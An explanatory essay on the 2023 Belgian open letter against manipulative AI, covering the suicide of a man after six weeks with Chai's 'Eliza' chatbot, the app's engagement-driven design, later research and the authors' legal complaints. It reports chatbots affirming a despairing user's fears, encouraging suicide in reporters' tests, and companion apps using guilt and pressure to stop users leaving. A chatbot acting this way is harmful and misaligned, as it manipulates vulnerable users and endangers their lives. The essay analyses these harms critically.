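# The 2023 Belgian Open Letter on Manipulative AI

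## What happened in Belgium, and what is known about the chatbot's part in it?

The Belgian open letter of March 2023, "We are not ready for manipulative AI – urgent need for action", called for protection against chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. Nathalie Smuha, Mieke De Ketelaere, Mark Coeckelbergh, Pierre Dewitte and Yves Poullet wrote it, and about fifty academics backed it. They published it the same week Belgians learned that a man had killed himself after talking with a chatbot on an app called Chai for six weeks.

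### Six weeks with "Eliza"

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) made the case public on 28 March 2023. The French-language newspaper had interviewed the man's widow for two hours and read the conversations saved on his devices. It called the couple by the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire because the widow wanted to keep their two young children out of the press.

Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a researcher in the health sector, where his employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. According to Claire, all went well until about two years before the interview. Then his enthusiasm faded, the results of his last publication disappointed him, and he set the thesis aside. He began to read about climate change and became obsessed with it. He withdrew from his family, stopped believing in any human solution to global warming and placed his hopes in technology,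 especially artificial intelligence. He also became very religious. About a year before his death, well before he found the chatbot, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment.

When Pierre began talking to "Eliza", he told his wife that it was a chatbot from an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. He typed more and more, on his phone and laptop. She and her relatives read the conversations only after his death. She compared the chatbot to a drug that he took morning and evening and could no longer do without.

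The conversations began as a rational discussion of overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and how technology might help. In La Libre's reading of the logs, the replies almost always supported Pierre's reasoning and seemed to deepen his worries. Later, when he wondered what would become of his wife and children, he received the reply that they were dead. He also received replies that he loved Eliza more than Claire and that Eliza would stay with him forever. Claire described a shift into a "mystical register", in which he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. The newspaper concluded that none of the replies discouraged him.

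La Libre reached Claire through De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethical and legal sides of AI at Vlerick Business School and later co-wrote the open letter. De Ketelaere had appeared on *Terzake*, a current-affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, to ask for more accountability from the companies behind systems like ChatGPT. Claire's father heard her and wrote to her. De Ketelaere met the family, put them in touch with the newspaper and sat in on the interview. The public record of the case therefore came largely through someone who already wanted stricter rules. This matters for what other journalists could check, though it is no reason to doubt the logs.

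### How the app produced its replies

Eliza ran on GPT-J, a language model that the research group EleutherAI had released as an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words, which lets it converse. Some early coverage wrongly attributed Eliza to ChatGPT or OpenAI. The Brussels Times corrected that error the next day.

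The US company Chai Research had altered GPT-J a good deal, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a company paper from the same month. Chai trained the model further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversation had made it bland. It then added a smaller "reward model", which estimated how likely a reply was to engage the user. Chai trained this second model on its own user conversations, without anyone grading replies by hand. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back rather than leaving. At each turn the chatbot generated several candidate replies (four in one set of tests), and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. In live trials the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised user retention by more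 than 30%.

A score of this kind cannot show whether a reply keeps someone talking by amusing him or by feeding his dread, so a frightened man who answers every message counts as a success. However, Irvine and colleagues describe trials on large groups, and it is unknown whether the reward model picked the replies that Pierre received. The company did accept responsibility for the general tone. In Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), co-founder Thomas Rialan said it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

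*Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), a data-protection complaint of 15 April, describes how anyone with an account could customise a blank chatbot. The user gave it a name, an opening message, a "memory" describing its manner and its attitude to the person it would talk to, and a "prompt" that set the scene or gave a sample of the desired dialogue. The app apparently sent these settings to the model along with each message. Creators could share their chatbots with everyone else, and Chai published a ranking of the most popular ones by engagement and average conversation length. Vice found that the app's default chatbot was called "Eliza", but that a search for the name also brought up several user-made Elizas with different personalities. Neither Vice nor La Libre establishes which Eliza Pierre used.

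The term "ELIZA effect" comes from ELIZA, a simple program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. His assistant began to confide in it despite knowing what it was. *To chat or bot to chat*, an article on the ethics of chatbots in mental health, defines the effect as the tendency to ascribe to computers human traits and intentions that we may know they lack. ELIZA mostly repeated users' words back to them, while Chai's chatbot produced declarations of love and jealousy, which encourage the effect much more strongly.

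De Ketelaere at first suspected that people were involved in the chatbot's replies. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), an interview that ran in La Libre alongside the main article, she said the early exchanges in the logs looked standard to her. Later exclamation marks and phrases such as "Work sucks" led her to conclude that someone was using the chatbot to have fun with Pierre. She partly corrected herself in the same interview. She had first thought that developers could type replies live, but their online discussions showed that the rules forbade it, though they could load extracts of human dialogue into a chatbot beforehand. She still spoke of human manipulation and placed the whole scene in "the dark web".

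Her own complaint, less than three weeks later, describes something more ordinary. Chai was on sale in Apple's and Google's app stores. In the interview, she had called Eliza's references to earlier conversations a lie because chatbots do not remember, but the complaint states that Chai's chatbots retained what users had shared. The slangy, emotional style can also be explained without a hidden prankster, since the model was tuned on fiction and then on whatever kept people writing. A user-made personality could have made that style stronger, and her suspicion on that point remains unresolved. Dewitte and De Ketelaere conceded that the app's exact workings were hard to observe because its code was closed and Chai had recently suspended the desktop version.

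The technical account suggests that the app was doing roughly what its makers had built it to do, and that this was dangerous for Pierre. That gives the company a larger part in what happened than the first reading suggested, since a stranger who had been toying with Pierre would have been mainly at fault.

### What Chai changed, and what reporters found

The Flemish newspaper De Standaard wrote to Rialan before La Libre published its article. He replied that the bots "are meant to be friends" and that the company, a very small team, had never intended harm. A few days later he sent a screenshot to show that, since the day before La Libre published, the app had been urging users who mentioned suicide to contact an aid organisation. His co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that staff had worked around the clock on this help text from the moment they heard of the death.

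Reporters tested the app before and after Chai announced its help text. For De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), journalists built their own chatbot and posed as a depressed person. It gave a few uplifting replies and, moments later, encouraged suicide. No warning appeared, although the app repeatedly pushed a subscription at 14 euros a month. After the announcement, a Vice reporter asked the app outright for very harmful content about suicide and still got it. The testers provoked these conversations, one of them with a chatbot they had built, so the results are weak evidence about what Pierre read. They do show that the app had no working barrier and that adding a notice under a reply did not change the reply itself.

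Chai Research published two papers on safety in the following months, neither of which mentions the Belgian case. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, gave each new user one of five versions of the chatbot and counted how many returned after 30 days. The starting point was GPT-J tuned on novels, which the team had "found to contain some unsafe language" and which scored 50.5% on their safety measure. Further training that included users' own suggested replies, unfiltered, lowered the safety score to 45.7% and raised retention by 27.6%. Filtering that version raised its safety score to 62.2% and its retention to 34.5% above the starting point, so on the company's own figures the filter did not drive users away. The safest version scored 70.2% and had retention 20.6% above the starting point.

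The score came from a classifier built to detect toxic language, and a warm, agreeable answer to a man in despair contains none. The categories that the April paper lists for cleaning the training data cover hate, sexual content and violence, but not self-harm. In June, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) did include self-harm, but as entries in a list of unsafe terms, which Chai used to track the share of such words in each day's conversations. The paper also describes a screening step in which Chai ran thousands of old conversations through each new chatbot personality and discarded the personalities whose replies a classifier flagged. This screening might catch abusive replies, but a chatbot that steadily agreed with a frightened man for six weeks could pass it and all the other checks.

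### How strong is the case for causation?

Claire told La Libre that her husband would still be alive without Eliza, and the psychiatrist he had occasionally consulted agreed. Both had known him, unlike any of the outside commentators. Dewitte made a similarly strong claim, telling the newspaper Le Soir that an extremely strong emotional dependence had led the man to suicide. Vice reprinted the remarks.

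Tim Verheyden, who covers technology and society for VRT, was more doubtful. His newsroom and the magazine *Knack* had known of the case for weeks before La Libre published. VRT had asked the family's intermediary, an AI expert whom he did not name, whether the man had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic, and whether he was taking medication that can affect behaviour. The reply was that such questions were intrusive and sensational, and that the aim was to prevent further cases. VRT did not take part in the interview with the widow. La Libre had printed a very small part of six weeks of conversation, and Verheyden thought a direct link was hard to prove from it. He wrote that the excerpt showed, if anything, that the chatbot had not stopped the man.

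A grieving family has good reasons to keep a medical file private, so the refusal is not evidence that the file would have shown the chatbot was not to blame. But La Libre had already reported the visit to the emergency department, and De Standaard had mentioned a history of psychological difficulties, without details. Pierre had been isolated and fixated on the climate for at least a year and a half when he began using the app. His absorption in the chatbot could have been a symptom of a worsening illness as well as a cause of it, and very likely each made the other worse.

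The American psychologist Gary Marcus, who urged his readers to sign the Belgian letter, took a middle position that fits the evidence better than certainty either way. He wrote that causality could not be fully established, that such deaths generally have several causes, and that Pierre was clearly already vulnerable. But he saw reason to think the chatbot had contributed, since any competent professional would have recognised an imminent risk in the last conversation and urged immediate care. Verheyden had asked whether anyone should expect that of a chatbot. Some response to a user who speaks of suicide is a modest thing to expect from a product sold to millions of people as a friend, and Chai conceded this by adding one.

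Later clinical work also suggests that the printed excerpts were unlikely to provide an answer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusion or suicidal crisis, and finds that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. It also lists subtler harms that may come before any marked breakdown, including compulsive use, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot, all of which resemble Claire's description. Anyone judging Pierre's case on those terms would have to read the full six weeks of logs alongside his medical history.

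Retellings soon dropped the uncertainty. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), states that the death "directly resulted" from the chatbot's use, though according to the site, its entries do not represent the OECD's views. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, a medical paper, mistakenly attributes the Belgian chatbot to Weizenbaum, whose program was by then more than fifty years old.

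### The law in March 2023

The European Union had no general law on AI in force at the time. The AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, was still being negotiated. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few outright, allow high-risk systems only if their providers met duties such as documentation and human oversight, and place light obligations or none on most of the rest. De Ketelaere told Lovens that chatbots were classed as an acceptable risk and that she wanted them moved to the high-risk or the unacceptable category. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken with the family the week before the story broke. The Brussels Times reported that he called the death "a serious precedent that needs to be taken very seriously" and said that those who publish such content could not use the technology to avoid their responsibilities.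 He had also set up a working group to review the draft Act and propose changes.

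## What did the letter argue and ask for, and does its argument hold?

The letter came out one day after La Libre's article. In *opinion articles*, a list of press pieces on his website, Coeckelbergh dates both the Dutch version in the magazine Knack and the French version in La Libre to 29 March 2023. La Libre also printed a shortened version on page 33 of its 30 March edition. KU Leuven's law faculty put an English version on its website, and by 31 March an academic in Pisa was recommending it to colleagues.

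Smuha and Dewitte were legal researchers at KU Leuven, and Poullet was a law professor at the University of Namur. Coeckelbergh teaches the philosophy of technology at the University of Vienna. De Ketelaere signed for Vlerick and Imec, a Flemish research centre for chips and digital technology. According to the printed page, 50 academics co-signed the letter, including lawyers, engineers, doctors, philosophers and criminologists.

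### From a feeling to a bond

Smuha and her co-authors began by arguing that it is "in our human nature to react emotionally to realistic interactions" (English version), even when we do not want to. Once users feel that they are dealing with something that has an inner life, they form a bond with it, perhaps without noticing. The bond exposes them to manipulation and can undermine their autonomy. The co-authors called this emotional manipulation, presented the Belgian death as one of its most extreme consequences, and warned of subtler ones.

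They then concluded that labelling chatbots would not necessarily prevent emotional attachment. The draft AI Act required little more of a chatbot's provider than to tell users that they were talking to a machine. Such a notice would help if users reacted emotionally because they mistakenly believed a person was typing. But if they react because the conversation is realistic, they can read the notice, believe it and become attached anyway. That inference is sound, and the case of Pierre, who knew that Eliza was a chatbot, illustrates it.

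The step from the bond to manipulation is weaker. When a person is attached to a chatbot, whoever controls it has some power over that person, but manipulation requires using that power. In March 2023 the five authors had little evidence that chatbots used it. Apart from the Belgian case, the letter mentioned other users who had described manipulative effects, linking to a report in The Verge about the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

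It is also unclear who the manipulator is. Many definitions of manipulation require an intention to influence someone covertly, and it is doubtful that a language model has such intentions. *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023), a review article, concludes that manipulation through AI does not differ in kind from manipulation between people, though some features of the technology may help it get past a person's defences. In Chai's case, the intention can be attributed to the company, which selected replies for how well they kept users writing. As the letter uses the word, manipulation does not require intention, only influence that works through the bond and weakens the user's autonomy.

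### What the five asked for

Their demands fall into two groups, one for immediate action and one for legislators. They wanted a campaign to raise public awareness of the risks, better education at all levels, investment in research on how AI affects fundamental rights, and a broad public debate on the role AI should play in society. They also wanted developers to identify and deal with the risks of their systems before release, and governments to adopt a protective legal framework as soon as possible, with strong safeguards and checks in advance. The five expected the AI Act to take effect in 2025 at the earliest and described it as "too little, too late".

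The English version names data protection law, consumer law and, "if need be", targeted moratoria as instruments to use in the meantime. At the same point in the letter, the shortened French text asks only in general terms for all necessary measures. A reader of the printed newspaper would therefore have missed the call for moratoria, which is the letter's most forceful demand, and the idea that existing law could already do something.

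The call for an awareness campaign is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If people bond with a chatbot even when they know better, warning them about the danger should not protect them much better than a label does. A campaign makes more sense for the people around the user, since a spouse or doctor who had been warned might have asked Pierre more questions. In her interview with Lovens the day before, De Ketelaere had wanted campaigns aimed at doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists as well as the general public.

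The demand for checks before release follows more directly. De Ketelaere had compared chatbots with new medicines, which manufacturers must test for side effects before selling. The comparison is fair for a chatbot sold as a friend, although its side effects take weeks of conversation to appear, so a short test would miss them.

Some critics thought the legislative demand was pointless. Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist in Pisa, opposed strengthening the AI Act in a discussion on the Italian mailing list Nexa. Attardi (2023) argued that the draft's failure to foresee chatbots proved that any regulation would be inadequate while the technology moved so fast. He wanted governments to curb the dominance of the big technology companies and fund public research. His argument is strong against rules that list particular technologies, but much weaker against a rule about an effect on users,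 such as emotional manipulation, which would apply to whatever technology produced it.

### Do companion chatbots manipulate their users?

The best evidence on this came two years later and concerns companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps, including Chai, responded to 1,200 user farewells. About two in five replies used some tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some played on guilt, others hinted at something the user was about to miss, and a few role-played physically restraining the user. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, produced no such replies, so a company can build a companion that doesn't use these tactics.

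The team then reproduced the tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. This result strongly supports the letter's central worry.

This evidence fits the letter's explanation less well. The participants had talked with the chatbot only briefly and are very unlikely to have bonded with it. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment played little part. The tactics evidently also work on people who are not attached to the chatbot, but these experiments do not show whether they work better on someone who has been attached for weeks. The pushier messages also made participants more inclined to abandon the app, so competition may restrain the crudest versions, though this would do little to protect a user who cannot imagine leaving.

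### Does heavy use go with dependence?

The letter refers to a bond that undermines autonomy, which could mean manipulation, dependence or both. *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), a consumer complaint from June of that year, repeats the letter's reasoning almost word for word but lists "emotional dependence" and "emotional manipulation" as separate dangers. The distinction is useful because users can become dependent on a chatbot that does nothing to keep them using it.

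In the largest early trial of dependence on chatbots, run by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

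However, the researchers randomised the kind of conversation but let each participant decide how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. The trial also used ChatGPT, a general assistant, and an app built for companionship might have stronger effects. Drawing on the trial and a related study, *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bad outcomes to a subset of the most isolated participants. The letter had treated the danger as much the same for everyone, since everyone reacts emotionally. On this evidence, nearly everyone may react, but the harm is concentrated among people who have few others to talk to.

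Many users of companion chatbots are content with them. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) contrasts alarming news stories with several studies in which users described good experiences, and adds that researchers know little about the wider user base. Dohnány and colleagues also mention reports of users feeling happier and even having fewer suicidal thoughts. Such reports are evidence against banning all companion chatbots, but the letter did not ask for a ban. They are weaker evidence against the safeguards it demanded, because a product can help most of its users and still be dangerous to a few.

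### How a chatbot and a user can lead each other on

Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists or work in AI companies, give a fuller account of how a long conversation goes wrong. They borrow the term *folie à deux*, which psychiatrists use for two people who share and strengthen the same delusion. The process begins in training, when developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. People like to hear that they are right, so the model learns to agree.

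When a user voices a fear and the chatbot confirms it in fluent, confident language, this looks to him like support from an outside observer. He states the fear more firmly, and the model's next reply, which is based partly on his words, goes further still. This loop can form without anyone planning it, and it can also strengthen his belief that the chatbot cares about him.

To test the idea, the team simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a person with a given degree of paranoia who was worried about an incident at work. Another played the chatbot in one of six styles, ranging from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. Because no people took part, the experiment mainly shows how readily a model goes along with a troubled user. The claim that a chatbot can increase a person's paranoia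 rests on clinical experience and psychological research on biased reasoning.

This account fits the logs as La Libre described them, and it suggests a change to the letter's argument. Dohnány and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people easier to sway. In one study they cite, which used general knowledge questions, people changed their beliefs more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. The five saw the danger in the feeling of meeting a subjective entity, but for some users it may lie at least as much in the feeling of consulting a superior mind. The notice "this is an AI" might even increase the trust of someone who, like Pierre, had placed his hopes in AI.

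### Would reminders help?

The letter's claim that a label is not enough has held up well, though the evidence is more indirect than decisive. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes research in which people opened up more, and felt more comforted, when a chatbot had a human name and introduced itself as human, even when they suspected it was a bot. The researchers called the effects modest. Their result supports the letter's premise that people still respond socially to a chatbot when they know what it is. It also means that presentation has some influence, so a company that stopped presenting its chatbots as human would probably weaken that response a little.

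Users may not be deceived. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* reports on a study that explains attachment to chatbots as shared fiction. This would explain how people can feel deeply attached to a chatbot and still wipe its memory without remorse. An adult who knowingly takes part in a fiction has not obviously lost any autonomy, a possibility the letter does not address. But if the emotions persist even when users know the relationship is pretence, another notice telling them so is unlikely to remove them. Some users also stop treating the relationship as pretence, as Pierre seems to have done.

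The same question came up on the Nexa list within weeks of the letter. Giovanni Biscuolo asked whether a notice in every message, marking it as fiction, might break the user's trust. Tafani (2023) replied in *Un'alternativa a Pause Giant AI Experiments* by pointing to Replika, another companion app. Replika had carried a disclaimer while unlocking certain topics only for users who logged in several times on the same day, and a notice does little when the rest of the product works against it.

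Clinicians still disagree about reminders. Dr Whiteside, who works on suicide prevention, told *Psychiatric Times* (2025) that chatbots should always remind users that they are talking to a machine. Researchers who published in *npj Digital Medicine* are more sceptical. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* reports that they consider the AI Act's duty to disclose insufficient for vulnerable people and want enforceable standards for safety and monitoring. TU Dresden (2025) reports that they also want chatbots to state that they are not approved mental health tools, stop posing as therapists and recognise when a user needs professional help.

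None of these recommendations rests on a trial with people who were already attached to a chatbot. Reminders might harm that group. A lonely person who hears every few minutes that his only confidant is not a real one could feel rejected or learn to ignore the message. A notice at the start has little downside and seems worth having, but the letter was right that it should not be the main protection.

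### If the chatbot did not cause the death

The five called the death a "chatbot-incited suicide", but no one could establish that from the published excerpts. Without that claim, the letter loses its most powerful example and some of its urgency. Their conclusion that this was "not an isolated incident" also becomes doubtful, because it treats the death as the first confirmed case in a series.

Most of the letter's argument does not depend on whether the chatbot caused Pierre's death. People respond emotionally to chatbots even when they know they are talking to one, and this fact alone supports the letter's conclusion that labels are not enough. Companion apps also use manipulative tactics on users who are in no danger. The demand that companies check for foreseeable harm before release does not depend on the cause of his death either, because the logs show how the app answered a man in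 despair.

Proving that Pierre was ill before he began talking to Eliza would not settle much either. In a speech that Biscuolo quoted on the Nexa list, Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, pointed to a doctrine of American injury law under which a person who injures an unusually fragile victim is responsible for the full injury. The doctrine still requires that the defendant contributed to the harm, so it cannot fill the gap in the evidence about Eliza's role. But it does refute the idea that a company may design only for robust users.

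### The other letter of that week

The Belgian letter had to compete for attention with one from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. That letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was dated 22 March and made the news on 29 March, the day the Belgian letter appeared. *Des risques majeurs pour l'humanité* (Lovens, 2023) covered the two letters together at the end of the week. The pause letter already had more than a thousand signatories, including Elon Musk. According to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), the number passed 30,000 within a year.

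Tafani, the academic in Pisa, recommended the Belgian letter to the Nexa list as a less objectionable alternative to the pause letter. She accused the pause letter's signatories of dwelling on imaginary future dangers while ignoring people whom deceptive products were already harming. In a later message, she argued that talk of superhuman minds casts the companies as Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, the apprentice who conjures a force he cannot control. She thought they had more in common with the wolf who lures the little pigs to eat them.

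Chai, with its chatbots tuned for engagement, fits her description. Its underlying model, GPT-J, was far weaker than GPT-4, so a pause on training stronger models would not have changed the app. The Belgian letter targeted an existing product with an identifiable maker and users whom the law already partly protected.

People who worry most about advanced AI have a good reply. *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) includes comments by Nate Soares, co-author of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, on Adam Raine, an American teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Soares sees the case as a warning that the technology is fundamentally difficult to control. If developers cannot reliably keep a chatbot from harming a child, they have little reason to expect to control a system much more capable than they are. Losing control of such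 a system might affect everyone and leave no chance to learn from the failure. Consumer protection for companion apps, however good, would not prevent it.

The reply is a good reason to ask for more than the Belgian letter did, but not to delay what the letter asked for. Dohnány and colleagues describe a problem they call proxy failure, which connects the two concerns. Developers train a system on something they can measure, such as a user's approval, and the result drifts away from what they wanted, such as the user's long-term wellbeing. Chai's reward model is a crude example. Soares's fear is largely about the same mechanism in a far stronger system. Someone who takes that fear seriously should want regulators to practise on a small company with a chat app before they have to deal with such a system.

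The two letters also differed in who could act on them. No authority could impose a worldwide pause, and the six-month halt never took place. A targeted moratorium needed only a willing regulator. Italy's data protection authority had blocked Replika in February 2023, and it blocked ChatGPT on 31 March, two days after the Belgian letter appeared. The Future of Life Institute later published a statement on superintelligence. In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a moratorium in the usual sense, which brings it closer to what the Belgians had asked for.

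## What did the authors do under the laws that already existed?

The letter had named data protection and consumer law as tools to use until the AI Act arrived, and three of its five authors soon tried both. De Ketelaere, Dewitte and Smuha formed the Safe AI Companion Collective with Thomas Ghys, who runs a privacy-audit company. According to its *About us* page, the group aims to use existing rules to hold everyone behind companion chatbots accountable, from the makers of language models to app companies and individual developers. Two complaints against Chai followed the letter, one to the Belgian data protection authority in April 2023 and one to the economy ministry in June.

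In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte explained that Chai left part of the safety work on its chatbots to independent developers and rewarded them for engagement rather than safety. Chai's business practices were a practical ground for a complaint because such a complaint did not have to prove what caused Pierre's death.

### The data protection complaint

Dewitte and De Ketelaere filed the first complaint in their own names on 15 April, 17 days after the letter appeared. They based it on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which also covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. When a company has offices in the EU, one national authority usually leads the case and the others wait for it. Chai had no EU office, so the two argued that the Belgian authority could act alone.

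The complaint connects dangerous conversations to personal data through the GDPR's rules on risk. Before a company uses personal data in a risky way, it must carry out an impact assessment of what harm could follow and how to reduce it. The regulation's preamble counts physical and moral harm among the risks, as well as loss of privacy. A companion chatbot relies on what its users confide, so on this reading the assessment should cover the harm its replies can do.

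Dewitte and De Ketelaere found no sign that Chai had made one. They wanted engineers, ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and sociologists to take part, ideally with a sample of users that included minors. They considered the company's help text for suicidal users a one-off patch that apparently did not work. Dewitte reported that Chai's co-founder, William Beauchamp, had admitted on Reddit that the company had not thought about privacy.

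This part of the complaint comes closest to the letter's demand that companies deal with risks before release. The other alleged breaches are narrower and easier to prove:

- **Legal basis.** A company needs a specific legal ground for each use of personal data. Chai's privacy policy listed several grounds together, including consent and the company's own interests, without matching them to particular uses.
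- **Transparency.** The policy did not mention that Chai processed the content of conversations. It also gave no fixed period for keeping data and no proper contact details.
- **Minors.** Both app stores restricted Chai to users over 17, but the app did not check anyone's age. In one test, a chatbot carried on a sexual conversation after the user had said he or she was 13. Thomas Rialan, the other co-founder, had told a newspaper in 2022 that the audience was "mostly teenagers".
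- **Advertising.** The complainants recorded the app's traffic on an iPhone. It sent details such as the phone's exact location, battery level and advertising identifier to outside companies, without valid consent. They acknowledged that they had tested one phone in one place.

### Who answers for what a chatbot writes?

Most GDPR duties fall on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The complaint treats EleutherAI as the controller for the training of GPT-J, the language model behind the app. EleutherAI had trained the model on The Pile, more than 825 gigabytes of text from 22 collections, which inevitably contained personal information. Dewitte and De Ketelaere argued that EleutherAI had no legal ground for processing this information. They asked the authority to investigate the practice because apps like Chai are built on the resulting models, though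 they did not direct their complaint against EleutherAI.

They were less sure who was responsible for the conversations. Chai might be the only controller, with EleutherAI as its processor. The two might be joint controllers, because neither could have produced the replies without the other. Or EleutherAI might be responsible for using the conversations to improve its model, and Chai for using them to run the app.

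All of these possibilities assume that EleutherAI handled Chai users' conversations, but there is little reason to think it did, since Chai ran its own altered version of GPT-J. The Safe AI Companion Collective's *Companionship without privacy*, a longer legal analysis, later described Chai and EleutherAI as probably independent controllers, each responsible for its own work. That is more plausible, and it makes Chai responsible for the conversations.

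The same analysis argues that developers who publish chatbots on the app share responsibility with Chai. It relies on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the administrator of a Facebook fan page shares responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data, because the administrator's settings influence how Facebook processes it. A developer on Chai likewise steers the conversation by writing the chatbot's instructions, and may have a commercial motive, since Chai had launched a million-dollar competition for the most engaging models.

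The comparison is imperfect because the fan-page case concerned statistics about visitors, while a chatbot's maker mainly influences what it writes. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so someone who made an Eliza for private use would not be responsible under it. A hobbyist who shared one with strangers for fun is a harder case. In practice, an authority would achieve much more by pursuing the one company that could change every chatbot on the app.

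Dewitte and De Ketelaere asked the Belgian authority to investigate how the app worked and who was responsible for what. They also wanted it to restrict the unlawful processing, at least temporarily, order Chai to comply, and impose a fine that took account of the many minors among its users. They urged the authority to involve the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, so that countries would not reach different decisions about the same app. They said they did not want to ban generative AI as such.

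### A dangerous product presented as a friend

The consumer complaint of 3 June went to the economy ministry's contact point. Belgian law requires producers to ensure that their goods and services are reasonably safe under normal or foreseeable use. *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* argues that Chai's chatbots did not meet this standard because they could encourage suicidal thoughts and send users hateful, false or explicit messages. Product safety law fits the letter's concern better than data protection law does because it addresses the danger of the conversation itself.

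No safety standard for chatbots existed, so the complaint cited two sets of European Commission guidelines. Under the 2004 guidelines on dangerous consumer products, producers should assess risks before they sell anything, with attention to vulnerable groups. The 2019 guidelines on AI ethics are voluntary, so they could help show what a careful company would do but could not make the app illegal.

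The complaint also objects to how Chai presented its product. The company advertised the chatbots as "friends", and neither its website nor the app stores adequately warned that their messages could be false, sexual or violent. The complaint calls this a misleading commercial practice. It adds that Chai did not make it clear enough that users were talking to a computer, and that minors of any age could use the app without a parent's consent. Chai's own terms of service gave European users the protection of their home country's law, which made it hard for the company to argue that Belgian law did not apply.

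The complaint asked the ministry to investigate and the minister to consider "appropriate measures", without saying what those should be. Missing warnings are easy to prove, but the ministry could have agreed with everything the complaint said about them and only ordered Chai to add a notice, which the letter had said was not enough.

### What became of the complaints?

Neither complaint has a publicly known outcome. The table of contents of *Jaarverslag 2023*, the annual report of the data protection authority (Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit), lists no case about Chai. The authority received 15% more complaints in 2023 than in 2022, and many of its new staff started only towards the end of 2023. The Safe AI Companion Collective still lists the two complaints as its latest news at the top of its home page.

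The authority may have closed the case without anyone noticing, because it publishes decisions with the names removed. The Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit's *Beslissing 90/2025* (2025), for example, calls the parties X and Y and omits the names of the websites concerned. A dismissal of the Chai complaint could be anonymised in the same way.

Another possible obstacle is the complainants' standing. The authority explained in a note on procedure (Autorité de protection des données, 2021) that acting in the public interest is not enough, and that people who complain about the use of other people's data must show a personal link to it. Dewitte and De Ketelaere had talked to Chai's chatbots while gathering evidence, so the company had presumably processed their data too. Nothing indicates that the authority rejected the complaint on this ground.

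Yves Poullet, who co-wrote the letter, also sat on the authority's Litigation Chamber, which decides such cases, as one of six members under its president. He had not signed the complaint, but he would presumably have had to stand aside.

### Italy used the same law

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, had shown in February 2023 that the GDPR could stop a companion chatbot quickly. It blocked Replika after press reports of tests in which the app gave children unsuitable replies, and it objected that the app did not check users' ages. Its decision in the full case, the Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), came 26 months after the block. The authority announced a €5 million fine for Replika's maker, Luka, in *AI* (2025). A court challenge was pending when the authority published the decision.

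The EDPB's *AI*, a summary on the European board's website, lists breaches that overlap heavily with those alleged in Belgium. Both lists include breaches of the rules on legal grounds, informing users and building safeguards into a product from the start. According to PYMNTS, the Garante also announced a separate inquiry into the legal basis for the AI system's processing, including its training. Dewitte and De Ketelaere had raised the same problem about EleutherAI. The facts about Chai could still have turned out differently, but a weak legal theory probably doesn't explain the silence in Belgium.

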